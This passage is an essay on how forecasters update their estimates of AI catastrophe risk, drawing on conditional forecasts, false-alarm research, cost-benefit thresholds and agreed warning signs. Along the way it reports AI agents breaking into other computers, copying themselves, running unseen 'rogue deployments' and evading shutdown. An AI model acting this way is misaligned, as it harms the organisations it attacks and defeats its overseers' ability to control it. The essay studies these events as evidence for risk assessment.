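Timing explains a good deal of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outthink people in nearly every economically important field by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, would happen within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future,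 while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The definition of catastrophe also widened the gap, because it leaves out a future in which billions of people survive but have permanently lost control to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

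The researchers and participants thought of about 250 events that might change people's minds, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table gives the medians for six of these questions. The starting estimates, for comparison with the last two columns, were about 0.1% and 25%.

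| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, worried group | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if it happens, worried group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown "in the wild" | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
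| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.75% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |

Only the mathematical question has clearly been answered. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, which the sceptics had thought more likely than the worried group had. Yet neither group had expected this to change their view of the risk much. Both already thought AI would become very capable, so they could learn little about extinction from a spectacular demonstration of ability.

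The question about copying and evading shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the groups most, but by only about 5% for a typical pair. A "yes" would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the worried group would hardly react, partly because some of them would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if nobody had found such abilities by 2030.

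That question remains open, but developments in AI have moved the answer towards "yes". The Guardian's *‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026) describes a test by Palisade Research in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves onto them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR also thought the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. If Cotra's prediction for early 2027 comes true, the sceptics' 1% will look much too low.

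The answer to the question about disabling an AI depends on the question's wording. Agents have done things on the institute's list of power-seeking behaviour, which includes hacking. But a company that stops its agents and keeps using the model has arguably not tried to disable the system. The answers to the other three questions depend on what forecasters and researchers think in 2030.

The small changes in the sceptics' columns needn't mean they were closed-minded. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, because a larger chance would by itself put the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that people may imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies a powerful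 government, while a sceptic may picture some harmless behaviour that technically qualifies.

Each group would also learn a lot if people like them changed their minds. The sceptics would become about ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but wouldn't react at all if leading safety researchers became less worried. It is sensible to trust people whose judgement you know. But if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their minds, they may all keep their view despite evidence that would have persuaded each of them alone. The team later published the study in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

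### People who moved, and one who wouldn't

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not being worried. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes his explanation of why he later changed his mind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter about AI had led him to conclude that no established field had the relevant expertise. Experts who haven't studied a danger will be silent about it whether or not it is real, so Karnofsky was right to stop finding their silence reassuring. This change removed a reason for doubt, but it wasn't evidence that the danger was real.

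Until 2023 Hinton thought AI cleverer than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He then shortened his estimate to between five and 20 years, because language models had impressed him and he had come to think that digital networks might learn in a better way than brains do. Many copies of one network can each study different material and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do. This is a good reason to expect very capable AI sooner, but a weaker reason to think it would turn on people, for which Hinton has a separate argument about subgoals.

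People have also become less worried. Six of the 11 worried participants in the institute's project lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Three said that governments and the public took the danger more seriously after GPT-4 appeared than they had expected, and one of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Someone who becomes less worried because regulation looks likely should become more worried again if it doesn't come.

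In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it at more than 10%. In a 2023 essay he wrote that new AI systems had alarmed him more than he thought they should have, since he had already expected them. He argued that someone who is sure a future machine will frighten them should be frightened already. The same applies to a sceptic who says, "I'll worry when an AI hides copies of itself," and thinks this will probably happen within a few years.

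One sceptic, whom the study calls James, wouldn't change his mind much even if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. He gave five reasons. The AI might only barely have these abilities, and it might never use them outside a test. Using them wouldn't necessarily harm anyone. People would probably strengthen their safeguards in response. And the AI might still be unable to improve itself. He also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and said he would judge the risk over the next few centuries quite differently from the risk this century.

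James's reasons are useful because events could prove most of them wrong. In the 2026 break-ins, agents attacked real companies, which weakens the idea that dangerous abilities might stay inside tests. The break-ins don't show that an AI could improve itself or kill everyone. As companies release new agents, it will become clear whether people respond with better safeguards. If they don't, James will have lost one of his main reasons for keeping his current view.

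### Changing the claim after the event

A sceptic can avoid admitting a mistake by changing what they claim to have denied. Someone who said that AI would never break out of a test may say afterwards that it was only a software fault, or that an AI hasn't escaped until it has escaped for good. These may be fair points about extinction, but the sceptic should still count the original prediction as a failure and then ask how much it matters. Sometimes a sceptic did deny only the more extreme outcome, and readers can check this against what the sceptic wrote before the event.

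Worried people can make the opposite mistake and treat every incident as proof of the whole prediction. If they also say that a well-behaved AI must be hiding its intentions, their estimate rises whether the AI behaves well or badly, which breaks the rule about averages.

People who look for alarming incidents will find some, so a list of them also needs careful handling. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes it as a tempting mistake to ignore everything a one-sided arguer presents, since a mathematical proof is still valid if its author was determined to find it. The post recommends asking how strong a case such a person could have made whether or not they were right, and updating only if the actual case is stronger or weaker than that. With millions of people using AI agents, a determined campaigner could find a dozen examples of odd behaviour in any month. An attack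 by hundreds of agents on another company is much more than one would expect such a search to find.

Public reaction to an incident is a poor guide to what the incident proves. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates past events by the harm they did and by their relevance to the danger campaigners feared. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident did too little harm to measure, but it strengthened the case for stricter safety rules, and no new American plant began construction for decades. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet opposition to these crops rose sharply in many European countries in the following years. Covid-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but that suspicion led to no major change in virus research policy. AI Impacts checked some of these cases less thoroughly than others, but together they are a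 good reason not to judge the 2026 break-ins by how much news coverage they received.

### Warners who have been wrong before

In Alexander's example of the untested drug, the friend's warnings were wrong several times before the last one came true. Alexander similarly notes that people who said every year that Fidel Castro might die soon were wrong for decades, but their mistakes were no evidence that Castro was immortal.

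This defence works for a while and then fails rather suddenly. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a disaster will strike within the next 1,000 days, and thinks each day equally likely. After 500 quiet days they should still be 98% sure, but after 990 they should be only about 50% sure. With Castro, everyone knew roughly when the time would run out, because we know how long people live. We have no comparable data for AI, so people who warn of catastrophe have to set their own deadline.

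Past errors also show how readily a person raises the alarm. Suppose someone warns of disaster in 90% of the years that precede one and in 10% of ordinary years. A warning from them then multiplies the odds of disaster by nine. If their record shows that they actually warn in 60% of ordinary years, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The record makes their next warning weak evidence, but it doesn't make the disaster less likely than the listener already thought.

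Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology and Hinton was wrong about radiologists, so the dates they predict are less trustworthy. Those mistakes don't affect the records of what OpenAI's agents did, which investigators have read for themselves.

People sometimes keep heeding warnings after a false alarm. In 1996 officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents and found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people left the next time.

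Research on tornadoes is more divided. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether that person took shelter. Residents didn't know how often their local warnings were false, and they overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, while the survey relied on what people said, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

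An experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests a way to limit the damage. They had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly rarer did little to improve the decisions, but telling people the probability of frost made them follow the advice more often and decide better. Someone told that there is a 10% chance of disaster has no reason to feel misled when it doesn't happen. However, people can't learn from experience how reliable extinction warnings are, as they can with warnings of frequent events like tornadoes and frost.

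### When a precaution is worth its cost

A sceptic who has moved from 2% to 6% still thinks that a catastrophe is very unlikely, but may have good reason to support precautions against it. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L the harm it would do, r the share of the danger that a precaution would remove, and C what the precaution costs. On average, the precaution prevents harm of p × r × L, so it is worth its cost if

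p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L).

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a precaution costs, and the precaution would remove a tenth of the danger. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it. If the precaution removed half the danger, the threshold would fall to 0.2%.

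Several sceptics in the institute's project reasoned this way. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within some five-year period before 2100.

The formula can also count against a precaution. A halt to AI development might prevent medical discoveries, and it might leave the technology to a more careless country, as Cowen fears. Both harms belong in C and can be large. C is much smaller for some other precautions, such as investigating break-ins and publishing the results. A sceptic could support those at a probability too low to justify a halt.

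One objection is that if L is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero, and any tiny chance of a vast disaster would justify almost any precaution. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion people. You don't believe him, but you may not be sure that the chance is below one in a trillion. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) proposes that such a claim should influence a decision only if we are confident that the probability is above some minimum and the harm below some maximum, and have looked for other dangers that would score as high or higher.

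The mugger's threat fails these conditions because nobody can set a minimum for the chance that he has magic powers. An equally absurd story, in which paying him causes the deaths, would support keeping the wallet. The risk of AI catastrophe comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Half of the AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5% or more, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The harm is also very large even if we count only the eight billion people alive now. But one of the sceptics in the institute's project put the risk at one in a billion. If that is anywhere near right, nobody could distinguish it from one in a trillion, and multiplying it by a huge loss would be meaningless.

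Even if p is 5%, r can cause the same problem. If nobody knows whether a proposed law would remove a tenth of the danger, remove a billionth of it, or make things worse, the size of the catastrophe alone can't justify the law. Supporters have to explain how it would reduce the danger.

### Agreeing on the signs in advance

Much of the quarrel over the 2026 break-ins arose because few people had said beforehand what such an event would mean. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way for experts to choose warning signs in advance, which they call canaries after the birds miners took underground to detect bad air.

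The method starts from an event that people want warning of, such as AI becoming able to manipulate elections. Researchers ask experts what still stands in the way. The questions should be about what the experts know from their own work, not about the distant future. For example, someone who runs online political campaigns might say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a machine. Overcoming each obstacle then becomes a milestone for AI.

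Experts from several fields then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second possible. They argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree. Finally, they look for milestones that have many arrows leading from them, or that every route to the event must pass through. These are the canaries, because reaching one means much more progress may soon follow.

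Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking, using interviews with 25 experts. They drew the map themselves, as an illustration. One of their three canaries was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts an AI can separate and recombine, which they thought would lead to grammar and mathematical reasoning, among other things. AI has since become extremely good at both, but nobody announced that it had reached this milestone. Either AI reached it unnoticed or the map was wrong, and it is hard to say which because there was no agreed test for the milestone.

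They also acknowledge that a map of what AI still lacks could help people build it, and that progress after a canary might be too fast for anyone to use the warning. They prefer too many canaries to too few, because watching a useless one wastes a little money, while missing a real one could be far worse. That is reasonable if the sign only tells people to look more closely, but it would be a bad rule for signs that trigger a costly halt, because each false alarm would then be expensive.

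A canary of this kind is a sign that an ability is near, but people could still disagree about whether the ability is dangerous. A sceptic therefore needs to write down a probability as well as a sign. For example, the sign might be evaluators finding by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% might give this finding a 60% chance if a catastrophe is coming and 15% if not. The finding would then raise the sceptic's estimate to about 7.5%, and its absence by the deadline would lower it to about 1%. A worried person could write down their own figures for the same question, and each could check the other's for consistency.

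They would also have to agree on what counts as evading shutdown. It could mean that several copies of a program restart one another when someone turns one off, which is fairly easy to arrange, or that an AI breaks into well-guarded data centres and runs there while its makers try to stop it. The sceptic's 15% might be far too low for the easy version and far too high for the hard one, so they need to settle the wording before the evaluators publish anything.
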